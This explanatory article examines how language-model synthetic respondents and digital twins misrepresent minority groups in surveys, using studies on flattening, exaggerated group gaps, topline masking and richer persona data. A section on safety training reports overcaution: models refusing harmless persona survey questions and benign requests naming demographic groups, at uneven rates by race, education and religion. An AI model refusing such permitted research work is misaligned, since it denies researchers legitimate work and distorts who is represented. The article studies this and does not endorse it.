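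A synthetic respondent resembles a typical person with the same profile much more than it resembles the actual person. The models' answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the people they were imitating. A simple statistical model, trained on other people's answers and given the same 31 facts, reached 0.44.

None of the 31 facts was race or ethnicity, so applying this result to ethnic minorities is an inference. It seems reasonable because race is often one of the few details in a persona prompt and, according to *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026), most methods leave out people's values and habits.

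A study of musical taste provides direct evidence about race. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek imitate 9,249 participants in a 2012 American survey that asked whether they liked each of 17 kinds of music. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely White people were than others to like a genre, after adjusting for age, income, gender, education and urban residence.

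| Genre | Real participants | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Folk | +10 | +48 |
| Hip-hop | −11 | −43 |
| Reggae | −4 | −40 |
| Pop | +8 | −17 |
| Gospel | −13 | −6 |

The models greatly exaggerated some racial differences and reversed the difference for pop music. They also understated the difference for gospel, so a racial label doesn't always push answers towards the stereotype.

Labels can also lead models to invent a difference in private experience. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025) had five models complete a questionnaire about abortion stigma as 627 invented women whose traits, as a group, matched those of a sample of American clinic patients. Four of the models portrayed Black women as significantly more worried about other people's judgment than White women. Among the real patients, White women were more worried, though this comparison rests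 on a single clinic sample.

Li and colleagues found that adding religion to GPT-4's personas could change the simulated national result on abortion policy. With no persona, or with personas that gave sex, race and education, GPT-4 mostly said that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, an answer that about half of the real participants also chose. When the personas also included religion, GPT-4's most common answer overall was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger, which 23% of real participants chose. In a real survey, breaking the answers down by religion does not change the national result, because the answers come from the same people.

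If the same label shapes a respondent's answers to many questions, the answers will also fit together too neatly. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Constraint, which is how closely people's opinions on different subjects go together, was substantially higher in the models. When they removed the part due to demographic traits, constraint fell far more for the models than for people, which suggests that the personas produced much of the constraint in the synthetic answers. The models also overstated the main pattern of opinion and missed weaker ones.

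Some traits have about the right influence. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, changing one persona detail at a time produced differences by job role and education roughly as large as those among people, along with a small gender difference that the human data lacked. Sometimes the persona hardly matters. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that models tend to keep one viewpoint whatever traits they are given. Suchecki and Florès saw this on one question, where GPT-5-mini made 89% of its respondents "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of real people. A model can therefore exaggerate how much a group differs from others on one question and erase the difference on another.

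### Too uniform and too far apart

Flattening makes people within a group too alike, and over-determination makes the groups too different from each other, so a model can do both at once. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a policy from 0 to 100. Their true averages are 45 and 55, and the standard deviation within each group is 20. A model gives them averages of 35 and 65, with a standard deviation of 8 within each group.

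Each true average is 5 points from the overall average of 50, so the variance between the groups is 5² = 25. The variance within them is 20² = 400. Group membership therefore explains 25 ÷ 425, or about 6%, of the total variance. In the model's version, it explains 225 ÷ 289, or about 78%.

| | Real people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 45 and 55 | 35 and 65 |
| Variance between groups | 25 | 225 |
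| Variance within groups | 400 | 64 |
| Share explained by membership | 6% | 78% |
| Standard deviation of everyone together | 20.6 | 17 |

The model's ratings vary less within each group and differ more between the groups than real ratings do. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the less favourable group will like the policy more than a random member of the other group about 36% of the time in reality, but about 0.4% of the time in the model's version.

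The topline is 50 in both cases, and the overall spread is only slightly too small, so a buyer who checked those two figures would probably accept the simulation.

Political scientists found this combination in an early ChatGPT experiment that Li and colleagues build on. The political scientists gave the model the profiles of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and had it rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly each person felt towards various groups. The overall averages looked reasonable, but the ratings varied too little, especially those of racial and religious groups. Simulated Democrats also rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Republicans were too extreme as well, especially Black Republicans.

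Such errors can lead researchers to plan surveys that are far too small. Real partisans rated their own party about 55 points above the other one, with a standard deviation of 31. ChatGPT's simulated partisans showed a gap of about 60 points, with a standard deviation of 16. Anyone who used ChatGPT's figures to plan a study of whether this gap had grown since 2012 would have recruited 33 people, but would have needed nearly ten times as many based on the real figures.

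The political scientists also estimated how each trait, such as race or income, related to each feeling, holding the other traits constant. In 48% of cases, the estimate from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from the human one, and about a third of those estimates pointed in the opposite direction. These results come from one 2023 model, and its prompts included party and ideology, which should have made the task easier.

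### Safety and helpfulness training changes or blocks answers

Developers try to make a model helpful and keep it from doing harm by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This makes sense for an assistant, but a simulated respondent sometimes has to be unhelpful, prejudiced or upset.

Outright refusals are the clearest evidence, because they often include a reason. In the abortion study, one of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes replied that it could not create content that condoned abortion, or that the persona was a minor. Sharma and colleagues ran every persona three times, and the model refused at least once for 8% of White personas, 18% of Black ones and 25% of Asian ones. The rate was 61% for women who had not finished high school and 4% for those with some college education. It was 43% for very religious women and 8% for somewhat religious ones.

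Researchers normally discard refusals, but doing so here would change who is in the sample. Removing every persona that the model refused at least once would reduce the share of women who had not finished high school from 7.8% to 3.7%. However, some groups had few personas (32 Asian personas, for example), the model is small and old, and the other four models, including GPT-5.4, never refused.

Other models also refuse some questions. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) reports refusal rates of up to 6.7% among a few models, on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), naming a demographic group can be enough to make a model refuse a harmless request. Models often protected prominent racial and religious groups more strongly than disabled people, so a model might answer a question for one minority but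 refuse the same question for another.

A model that does answer may give a more agreeable answer than the real person would. Suchecki and Florès found that both of their models simulated people as more interested in politics, more worried about climate change, more willing to accept immigrants of another ethnic group, and less religious than they really were. Across the 15 questions, the average answer was off by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. This shift would probably misrepresent devout or socially conservative minorities the most, because it moves them away from the views that set them apart. In the musical taste study, real participants liked 24% of the genres, while synthetic participants liked between 40% and 46%. Ma and colleagues suspect that training for agreeableness made the models say yes too often.

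Neither study shows that this training caused the errors, since neither compared the same model before and after it. The ChatGPT experiment comes slightly closer, because the political scientists ran identical prompts in April and July 2023, before and after an OpenAI update, and the coldest ratings became noticeably warmer. They suggested that further training on human feedback might have stopped the model from expressing strong dislike of any group, but OpenAI had not said what it changed.

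The choice of raters may matter too. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) finds that demographic groups differ in what they judge harmful, and warns that averaging their ratings may exclude some groups' views. Suppose most raters find a blunt remark about the police offensive, but most Black raters don't. A model trained on the average rating will learn to avoid the remark, even when it is answering as a Black man who would make it.

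### Some groups have left little text

Wang and colleagues point out that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, and that some cultures pass on knowledge more through speech than writing. People in these groups are unlikely to have written much of the text used to train models.

A language model asked to answer as a member of a minority group will pick a number from 1 to 5 even if its training data contains almost nothing about that group, whereas a census-based simulation would leave a gap. The model has to base its answer on something else, perhaps the majority's opinions or a few outsiders' descriptions. Scarce text about a group therefore probably makes misportrayal and flattening worse.

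Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. They tested two open models, with and without personas, on more than 70,000 answers from the U.S. part of the World Values Survey. Adding a persona brought no clear improvement overall and often made the models' answers worse. Results for most questions hardly changed, and the distortions were concentrated in a few questions and in underrepresented subgroups. But a group that is rare in a survey isn't necessarily rare in training text, so this evidence is only indirect.

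The musical taste study suggests that scarce text is not the main problem. If it were, models should be worst at imitating people who are poor, less educated or not White. Ma and colleagues measured how far each synthetic respondent's list of favourite genres differed from the real person's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lists were slightly less accurate for White people than for others (by 0.02), and were also less accurate for richer and better-educated people. Women were the only disadvantaged group that the models imitated less accurately. The result for race also depended on the music, since White people's lists were more accurate for popular genres and less accurate for unpopular ones.

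Ma and colleagues suggest that the kind of training text matters as well as the amount. The internet is full of claims about culture, such as that opera is for the elite and hip-hop for the young, but it contains few records of what a representative sample of people listen to. If Ma and colleagues are right, adding thousands of articles about hip-hop and Black identity would probably strengthen an association that the models already exaggerate.

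## How large the errors are, group by group

These causes can push a model's answers in different directions, so researchers can't use them to predict how wrong the model will be about a particular group. They have to ask people and the model the same questions and compare the answers.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), published by Pew Research Center on 30 September 2026, tested whether surveys of digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. It concluded that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

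The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the same report.

Republicans are on the list, even though tens of millions of Americans vote Republican and journalists write about them every day. A shortage of text therefore can't be the only cause of large errors.

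Pew polls real people for its own research and believes that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public, so it already had a view on the question. But academics who don't sell polls have reached similar conclusions. Pew's results varied with the AI model, as did those of a smaller study that measured the errors for several groups.

### Errors that don't show in the topline

A buyer can check a silicon sample's topline against published polls, and a close match is reassuring. It is very weak evidence about a minority, though. Suppose 12% of a population is Black, and 70% of Black people and 45% of everyone else agree with some statement. A model puts agreement at 85% among Black people and 43% among everyone else. The toplines are

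real: 0.12 × 70 + 0.88 × 45 = 48%

simulated: 0.12 × 85 + 0.88 × 43 = 48%

The simulated figure is 15 points too high for Black people and 2 points too low for everyone else, which widens the gap between them from 25 points to 42. The two errors cancel out in the overall figure because everyone else outnumbers Black people by about seven to one.

A minority's error barely affects the topline, even when other groups' errors don't offset it. The topline's error is the average of the groups' errors, weighted by each group's share of the population. If the model had been right about everyone else, the 15-point error would have moved the topline by 1.8 points, which is less than the margin of error Pew publishes for a survey of more than 5,000 people. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, an error of nearly 40 points would also stay within that margin. For a group that makes up 1%, the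 model could report unanimous opposition when the group was unanimously in favor, and the topline would move by one point.

The 70% and 85% figures come from *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025). Morris worked with Verasight, a company that surveys real people for its clients and so has a commercial reason to find fault with simulations. In June 2025, Verasight surveyed 1,500 American adults from its online panel. Morris then had several OpenAI models answer as each of them, using a prompt that gave the person's age, gender, race, education, income, state, region, ideology and party.

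The topline error, averaged over the answer options, ranged from 4 points for the best model, the small and inexpensive GPT-4o mini, to 23 for the worst. The table compares the share of human respondents who disapproved of Donald Trump's performance as president with the share of GPT-4o mini's simulated respondents who did.

| Group | Real respondents | Synthetic respondents | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
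| All adults | 55% | 60% | +5 |
| Black adults | 70% | 85% | +15 |
| Adults of other races | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| Young adults | 68% | 76% | +8 |

The model was off by only 4 points for Hispanic adults. The errors for Black adults and for adults of other races (those who are not White, Black or Hispanic) have opposite signs, so they partly cancel in the total. The average error across the demographic groups was 8 points, twice the topline error. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* later described the group errors as 10 points on average and up to 30 for the smallest groups.

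Some of the measured error must come from sampling error in the human poll. A random sample of 1,500 American adults would include about 180 Black people. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 7 points for a group that size, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 15. The figure for other races is based on fewer people. With 100 respondents, the margin would be about 10 points, which is still only half the gap for that group. Even a perfect simulation would differ from a poll of 180 people by 2 or 3 points on average, so most of an average error of 8 points comes from the model.

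A bigger reservation is that these figures cover only one question about one politician, and Morris chose the groups as illustrations. But the question should have been easy, because Americans' views of Trump closely follow party lines and the prompt included each person's party.

Morris also reports a correlation of 0.93 between the simulated and real results for groups. That sounds excellent, and a vendor could quote it truthfully, but the average error is still 8 points. Correlation measures whether the groups follow the same pattern in both sets of results, not how far apart the groups are. If a model doubled every group's distance from the average, the correlation would still be 1.

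The results got worse when Morris added 50 real people's profiles and answers to the prompt as examples. The correlation fell to 0.81, and the topline error rose from 4 points to 6.

### Less accurate than ignoring the group

A simulation of a group should at least be more accurate than assuming that the group thinks like everyone else, but some models' simulations are not.

It may seem odd that a model with some knowledge of a group can do worse than an estimate that uses none. Suppose a group's true figure is d points from the overall result. The model gets the overall result right but multiplies the group's distance from it by k. Then

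error of the model = |k − 1| × d

error of using the overall result = d

Simulating a group gives a smaller error than using the overall average only if k, the simulated group's distance from that average divided by the real group's distance, is between 0 and 2. The model more than doubles the real distance if k is above 2, and puts the group on the wrong side of the average if k is negative.

Exaggeration on that scale occurred in the musical taste study described earlier. The simulated gap between White people and others was nearly five times too large for folk music, about four times too large for hip-hop, and in the wrong direction for pop. The models would have been more accurate than the overall average only for gospel, where they showed about half of the real gap. A model can therefore get the direction of a group's difference right on most questions and still make the estimate worse.

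Bang and colleagues made this comparison with two small open models. One set of 113 questions came from polls published after the models were trained, with separate results for Democrats, Republicans and independents. The other set had 36 opinion questions from the General Social Survey between 2016 and 2022, with results for 20 demographic and political groups. For each estimate, the table shows how many randomly chosen members of the group a survey would need to be about as accurate.

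| Estimate for the group | Party groups, new polls | 20 groups, General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| The overall result, with no model | 11 | 36 |
| OLMo-3-7B, asked about the group | 3 | 6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, asked about the group | 6 | 8 |
| The overall result plus OLMo's estimate of the gap | 6 | 34 |
| The overall result plus Mistral's estimate of the gap | 13 | 28 |

These numbers are very low. When opinion is evenly split, three random interviews are typically off by about 29 points, 11 interviews by 15 points and 36 interviews by 8. The overall result is a better estimate of a group's opinion in the General Social Survey, presumably because men and women, or people with and without degrees, differ less from the population as a whole than Democrats and Republicans do. A model has more difficulty improving on that estimate when a group differs less from everyone else.

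In the last two rows, Bang and colleagues took the overall result from real people and used the model only to estimate how far the group differs from it. This should have favoured the models, because it removed any error in the overall result. The method was better than using the overall result alone in just one of the four cases, and that improvement was small enough to be chance.

The system for simulating European populations did slightly better than the national result, but it had learned from human answers to related surveys. A buyer who wants figures for a minority could reasonably ask a vendor first for a comparison with the national result, since it is easy to calculate once there are human answers to check against.

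### Black Republicans and the order of the details

People often suggest simulation for groups that are hard to reach. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, 2026) tested this with 18 models, from very small ones that run on a local computer to large commercial ones. They compared the models' answers with those in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans' political opinions. Earlier studies had typically used one model and a handful of questions. Shor, Kennedy and Austin covered a much wider set of policies, both divisive and uncontroversial, and checked overall percentages as well as individual answers.

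The models did better than random guessing, and the large commercial ones generally did best. But accuracy fell substantially for less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on a person's party on every issue, and much less evidence that they accurately used anything else in the profile.

Party stereotypes predict the views of a party's typical members fairly well, but those of its unusual members badly. Suppose 20% of Republicans overall support stricter limits on police searches, but 50% of Black Republicans do. A model that answers from party alone will estimate 20% for both groups, which is 30 percentage points too low for Black Republicans.

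A check on Black adults as a whole would probably miss the 30-point error for Black Republicans. If one in twelve Black adults is a Republican, that error changes the figure for all Black adults by 2.5 points and the national topline by about 0.3. A group's overall figure can therefore hide errors in its subgroups, just as a national topline can hide errors in groups. A vendor who publishes accurate figures for Black adults has not shown that the model is right about Black Republicans, Black immigrants or Black people over 80.

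A human poll can't easily fill the gap because, on the same assumptions, a national survey of 1,000 people would include about ten Black Republicans, far below Pew's minimum of 100. The shortage of respondents tempts researchers to simulate such combinations, but it also means they need an unusually large survey to discover that simulation fails.

Shor and colleagues also found that reordering the details in the persona prompts, without changing the wording or the information, could change the topline by ten points or more. The order in which a researcher records a real person's age and race doesn't change that person's views on taxes, although the order of the questions can affect their answers, because an earlier question affects how they think about a later one.

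An effect of that size makes many comparisons between groups hard to trust. If one study lists race first and finds a 10-point gap between Black and White respondents, while another lists party first and finds no gap, the difference may come only from the order of traits in the prompt. A user who knows the published result can also try several orders, keep the one that matches, and report the match as a successful validation. Shuffling the order for each respondent, as Kumagae and Kaneko did, at least prevents one arbitrary order from affecting all respondents in the same way, but it can't show which order gives the right answer.

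Shor and colleagues did not see enough improvement from older to newer models to suggest that these problems will disappear. More capable models have come out since they published their paper in January 2026, but in Morris's test OpenAI's newer o3 and GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o mini.

### Right answers from the wrong people

A simulation might pass all of these checks even if none of its simulated respondents resembles a real person. In the October 2026 study described earlier, Kumagae and Kaneko measured the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one. All six of their main models left some real respondents without a close match.

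A second score measures the distance in the other direction, from each simulated respondent to the nearest real one. A score of 1 again means that the simulated people are as close as a second human sample would be, and higher scores mean they are farther away. On the World Values Survey, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.28 for coverage of real people but only 0.72 in the other direction. Its simulated people were all close to a real person, and closer than real people are to each other, because they clustered around the typical answers. On the 2024 American National Election Studies, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B scored 1.35 for coverage and 1.21 in the other direction. It missed many real people and also produced combinations of answers that were unusually far from any real person's.

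These failures matter to anyone who wants to study a group's members as well as count them. A campaign might look for Black voters who favour both stricter immigration rules and higher welfare spending. A simulation like Llama's could include too few of them, while one like Qwen's might include many people with combinations of views that hardly any real voter holds.

Researchers usually check whether simulated opinions fit together by calculating the correlation between each pair of questions and comparing the results with human data. Kumagae and Kaneko found that one score summarizing this comparison can't detect when opinions don't fit together. They generated respondents whose answers to different questions were unrelated, and these respondents scored about as high as real people. This is probably because most pairs of survey questions are only weakly related, so a simulation that ignores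 every relationship is nearly right on average.

Kumagae and Kaneko calculated separate scores for hundreds of groups, some defined by as many as eight traits, but only for groups with at least 100 real respondents. A group therefore had to make up about 4% of the 2,594 American respondents in the World Values Survey, or nearly 2% of those in the larger election survey. American Jews, Muslims and Native Americans would mostly fall below the 4% threshold. The researchers had little choice, because simulated answers can't be scored without real ones to compare them with.

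### The groups that studies leave out

Sen and colleagues' review of 211 papers, described earlier, best shows which groups this research leaves out. Only 22% of the papers included any gender other than male and female. Non-binary people were among the groups that models portrayed worst in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so most studies could not have detected one of the better-documented failures. Of the papers that concluded models represent people well, 35% drew conclusions about gender without saying which genders they compared. Papers about nationality and social class were the most likely to leave their groups unspecified.

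Many papers also don't say which population they are about. The table shows how this relates to their conclusions.

| Population studied | Papers | Share concluding that models represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Not defined | 75 | 45% |
| United States, stated | 54 | 22% |
| United States, implied by the categories used | 34 | 14% |
| Other specific populations | 39 | 23% |
| The whole world | 9 | 11% |

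By these figures, about 34 of the 61 favourable papers don't specify whom the model is supposed to represent. Among the papers that specify or imply a population, only about 20% are favourable. A vague claim is easier to support than a precise one, and someone who reads only the conclusions of this literature will get too favourable an impression of it.

The review is limited to papers available before December 2024, and only 23% of them are about simulating people. Many of the others test, for example, whether a model gives equally good advice to different users. Sen and colleagues also counted a paper as favourable if it reported that a method had reduced bias, but a method can do that without making the model represent a group accurately. Their point about missing groups doesn't depend on how they counted conclusions. Their figures also suggest that minorities outside the United States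 get even less attention, since at least 88 of the 211 papers are about Americans and only 39 are about some other specific population.

Even when researchers have data on a minority, pooling it with everyone else's can hide how poorly a model represents that group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) gives an example from a related task, in which models stand in for the people who judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe. The dataset records the judges' age, education, gender and race, which define 13 groups. Four models passed as acceptable substitutes for the judges as a whole. When the researchers repeated the test within each group, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 failed for Latinx judges. The fourth model, the much smaller Gemma 3 12B, passed for every group.

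Judging a chatbot's replies is different from answering a survey, and one dataset isn't enough to conclude that Latinx people are generally the group that models get wrong. But the researchers found the problem without new data, just by running the same test 13 more times.

### Why the results disagree

Studies disagree about whether models make groups look too different or too similar. Pew found that digital twins exaggerate differences between groups. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found in an experiment for Verasight that the model pulled every party group towards an even split. The error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the topline.

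Both kinds of error can disappear in a survey's overall result. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a measure, and the two parties are the same size. If a model returns 76% and 22%, the gap between the parties shrinks by about a third, but overall support falls only from 50% to 49%.

Verasight has found models both exaggerating and shrinking group differences, so the disagreement isn't explained by who ran the poll. In its 2025 test, the simulated Black adults were too hostile to Trump, and Morris concluded that the models exaggerated polarisation. The studies used different questions, models and ways of describing people, and none of them varied one of these while holding the others fixed, so it is too early to say whether models in general exaggerate or shrink group differences.

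Topic explains some of the variation. Verasight's first report allows a fairly clean comparison because it used the same people and the same style of prompt across topics. Besides the question about Trump, Verasight asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. The zoning proposal became prominent after GPT-4o mini's training data ended, and it doesn't divide people neatly by party.

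| Answer | Real respondents | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The average error across the three answers is about 21 points, compared with 4 points for Trump's approval rating. The simulation also gets the most popular answer wrong, even if the people who didn't know are left out, since only 39% of the real respondents with an opinion wanted to limit the rules. A client who had tested the method on Trump's approval rating and then used it on housing policy would have been badly misled.

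The choice of measure can make similar results look like a success or a failure. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) classifies the results of Argyle and colleagues' work with GPT-3 as positive and those of the ChatGPT experiment from the previous section as mixed. Both gave a model short descriptions of participants in the American National Election Studies. The use of different models may account for part of the difference in results, but the measures also differed. The best-known test in the GPT-3 study was whether each person had voted for the Republican or the Democrat, while the ChatGPT experiment asked for ratings from 0 to 100.

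A question with two possible answers can't reveal flattening as a separate error. If a share p of a group chooses one answer, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a simulation that gets the share right also gets the spread right. On a scale from 0 to 100, a simulation's answers can have the correct average but vary far too little, as the ChatGPT experiment found. Shor and colleagues note that later researchers have generally cited that experiment to show how well models reproduce toplines. Those citations are accurate, but the experiment was meant as a warning.

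The wording of the prompt may also cause some of the errors that researchers attribute to the model. Morris's prompt told the model to return the most likely answer for the person described. As the previous section explained, always giving the most likely answer makes a majority view look unanimous. This could account for some of the exaggeration among Black adults. It could also explain why almost no simulated respondents answered "don't know", because an answer that 3% of people give is almost never the most likely answer for anybody. It can't explain the zoning result, though, since the model's most common answer there differed from the public's.

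Researchers can avoid this problem by asking models for percentages. In *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) had models estimate the distribution of a group's answers instead of questioning simulated individuals one at a time and counting their replies. This was consistently more accurate and cost much less. The size of the errors also varied more predictably across groups and questions, so users could better judge beforehand which estimates to distrust. Models evidently contain some information about groups that doesn't show up when they simulate members one at a time. However, asking for percentages produces only a forecast of a group's answers, not simulated individuals.

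## Whether more personal data and newer models reduce the errors

Many of the errors above come from personas with only a few traits, and vendors say they use far more information. According to *ai polls are fake polls*, Aaru gives its simulated people the news that such people would probably read, while its competitor Electric Twin adds its clients' data about their customers. If richer data and better models fix the problem, the error figures will become outdated.

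Research since 2025 shows that more personal data can make twins much better at predicting who will score higher than whom, especially on questions about people's circumstances. It has improved predictions of opinions less, and the twins of some groups are still less accurate than those of others.

### Twins with 500 answers each

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Peng, Gui and colleagues tested twins built from Twin-2K-500, the dataset from Olivier Toubia's team mentioned earlier. Participants had spent an average of almost two and a half hours on its questions, including 279 about personality and 85 that tested cognitive abilities. Each twin's prompt contained all of one person's answers. Toubia also worked on the new test, so the researchers had no obvious reason to want the twins to fail.

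Between April and June 2025, the researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, politics and luxury goods, and 1,784 took part. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article, and the researchers registered these in advance. They then asked the twins the same questions.

| Content of the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
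|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, as in the German study described earlier. Adding hundreds of answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved it. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins who gave higher answers. It improved more, but at 0.2 it is still weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

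The two measures can diverge because twins may rank people correctly but get their ratings wrong. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic facts might both answer 3, and each would be off by one point. Twins with the full data might answer 3 and 5, which is the right order, but each would still be off by one point.

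The interview-based twins of Park and colleagues had a much higher correlation, but that correlation compared each person's answers with their twin's across different questions. A model can score well on that measure just by predicting which statements most people agree with.

One of the five distortions Peng and colleagues found, which they call insufficient individuation, includes flattening. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave without any personal information (average distance 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they were imitating (0.252).

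Another error is stereotyping. Twins given all of a person's answers differed by only 0.132 from twins given 14 demographic facts, which suggests that the model relied on demographics and made little use of the rest. These distances exaggerate the problem somewhat. People answer inconsistently, so even a perfect twin's answers would differ from its human's, while two twins run on the same model share that model's tendencies.

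The distortion most directly relevant to minorities is representation bias, meaning that accuracy differs between groups. Twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes. They were more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance than for those at the extremes.

The twins' answers also had ideological biases. They showed more trust in other people than the answers of the people they simulated, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's health care, and more acceptance of hiring algorithms. The twins also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive.

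Finally, the twins were more rational and knowledgeable than the people they represented. They tended to correctly answer questions that people got wrong. They also tended to keep a preselected option, as people do, in a well-known experiment, but not in a new one on the same effect. The well-known experiment was probably in the model's training data, so a vendor that tests its twins on published experiments may be testing what the model has memorized.

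Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the participants' data. None had a higher correlation than the 0.232 reached by ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. Stronger models have come out since.

The limit may lie partly in the data. The researchers also trained a separate conventional statistical model for each outcome on the real answers of up to 650 participants, then used it to predict the other participants' answers. The correlation stayed below 0.29. A better language model might find patterns that this method missed, but 500 answers apparently predict a person's other opinions less well than one might expect. Still, the twins achieved the same correlation as a statistical model trained on about 180 people's answers to the question, without needing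 any of those answers.

### Trust in hospitals

An average can look acceptable even when the strongest opinions are missing, and those opinions matter in health care. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 500 ChatGPT-4 twins from the same dataset to rate ten statements about the health care system. They compared the ratings with those of 400 Philadelphia jurors from a study published in 2004.

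The twins' ratings varied less than the jurors' on all ten statements, and their standard deviation was about half as large on average. For "My medical records are kept private", it was 0.32 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.18 for the jurors. The twins also trusted the system more on several statements. On the quality of care, their average distrust was 1.42 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for the jurors.

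The twins were modeled on different people from the jurors, who answered about two decades earlier in a single city, so the differences between the averages may be partly real. It is much harder to believe that 500 Americans from across the country would nearly all give the same rating for medical privacy. A hospital that used these twins to plan its outreach would find hardly any deep distrust among them. Wu and colleagues compared results by age, gender and education but not by race, although 39% of the jurors were African American and distrust affects whether people seek care.

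### The strongest evidence for richer data

Results from the German household survey are more favorable to AI stand-ins. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested three models with five amounts of information per person, from 38 demographic facts alone to those facts plus 728 other answers. They also varied the format of the data and whether the model reasoned before answering. On average across these versions, giving the models the most information rather than the least raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points and the correlation by 0.22. The best correlation was 0.59, about three times the correlation Peng and colleagues reported for their standard twins.

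The gains were largest on difficult questions, where the most common answer was often wrong for the person. They levelled off as more data was added, and the last quarter of the data improved the correlation by only 0.006 on average. It didn't matter whether the researchers first added the questions that best distinguish people or added questions at random.

Keeping the original questions and answers usually produced more accurate twins than condensing them into a written portrait. One woman chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. Her portrait said only that she does not get annoyed, which loses the strength of her answer.

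Flattening was also much less severe. Averaged over all versions, the spread of the twins' answers was 0.99 times the human spread for Alibaba's Qwen 3, 0.88 for Google's Gemma 4 and 1.07 for Mistral's Ministral 3. But the spread can be realistic even if the twins with unusual views don't correspond to the people who hold them.

Some of the difference from the American study comes from which questions were hidden. Only seven of the 183 (about 4%) were about attitudes, values or personality. Most covered subjects such as migration, housing, work and income. If a prompt already contains dozens of facts about someone's job and home, a model can often work out another one. Predicting what the same person thinks about the police is a different task, and seven questions are too few to show how well the twins would do it.

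Kinzinger and Hartmann expect groups of such twins to match the averages and variety of real groups better than simple personas do. That is plausible, but they measured how well the twins matched individuals, so we don't yet know whether the improvement extends to every minority.

### Verasight's tests

Verasight has tried several times to improve the simulations from its first report. The company sells surveys of real people, so it profits if customers distrust synthetic ones. After the 2026 midterm elections, it advertised that national polls using its data had come within about 2 points of the House popular vote, while polling averages had missed by more than 4. But its reports describe its methods in some detail, so others can check them.

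In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) gave the model each person's voting record and opinion of Donald Trump's tariffs, told it to reason step by step, and switched to GPT-5. They tested four versions on three questions, and a different version was best each time. Every version with added information did worse than the original on Trump's approval rating. The version with the most information had an error of 11.3 points on immigration. Someone who chose a version because it predicted an election well could therefore have chosen the worst one for another question.

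In June 2026, Morris and colleagues reported on a more elaborate system, which drew 1,000 simulated citizens from census records and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each one's party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then gave the probability of each answer. The system was off by about 2 points on Trump's approval and on voting intentions for Congress, close to the error of an ordinary poll. Its average error over 16 questions was 6.6 points. It was off by 12.8 points on the share of people who had heard about recent events in Venezuela, which took place after the model's training.

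Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Most of the error came from the model and the estimated traits, which a larger sample can't fix. The result for larger samples is sometimes relevant to vendors' claims about very large panels, but it doesn't show whether richer data would help, because each simulated person had the same amount of information. Step-by-step reasoning helped more this time, cutting the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points.

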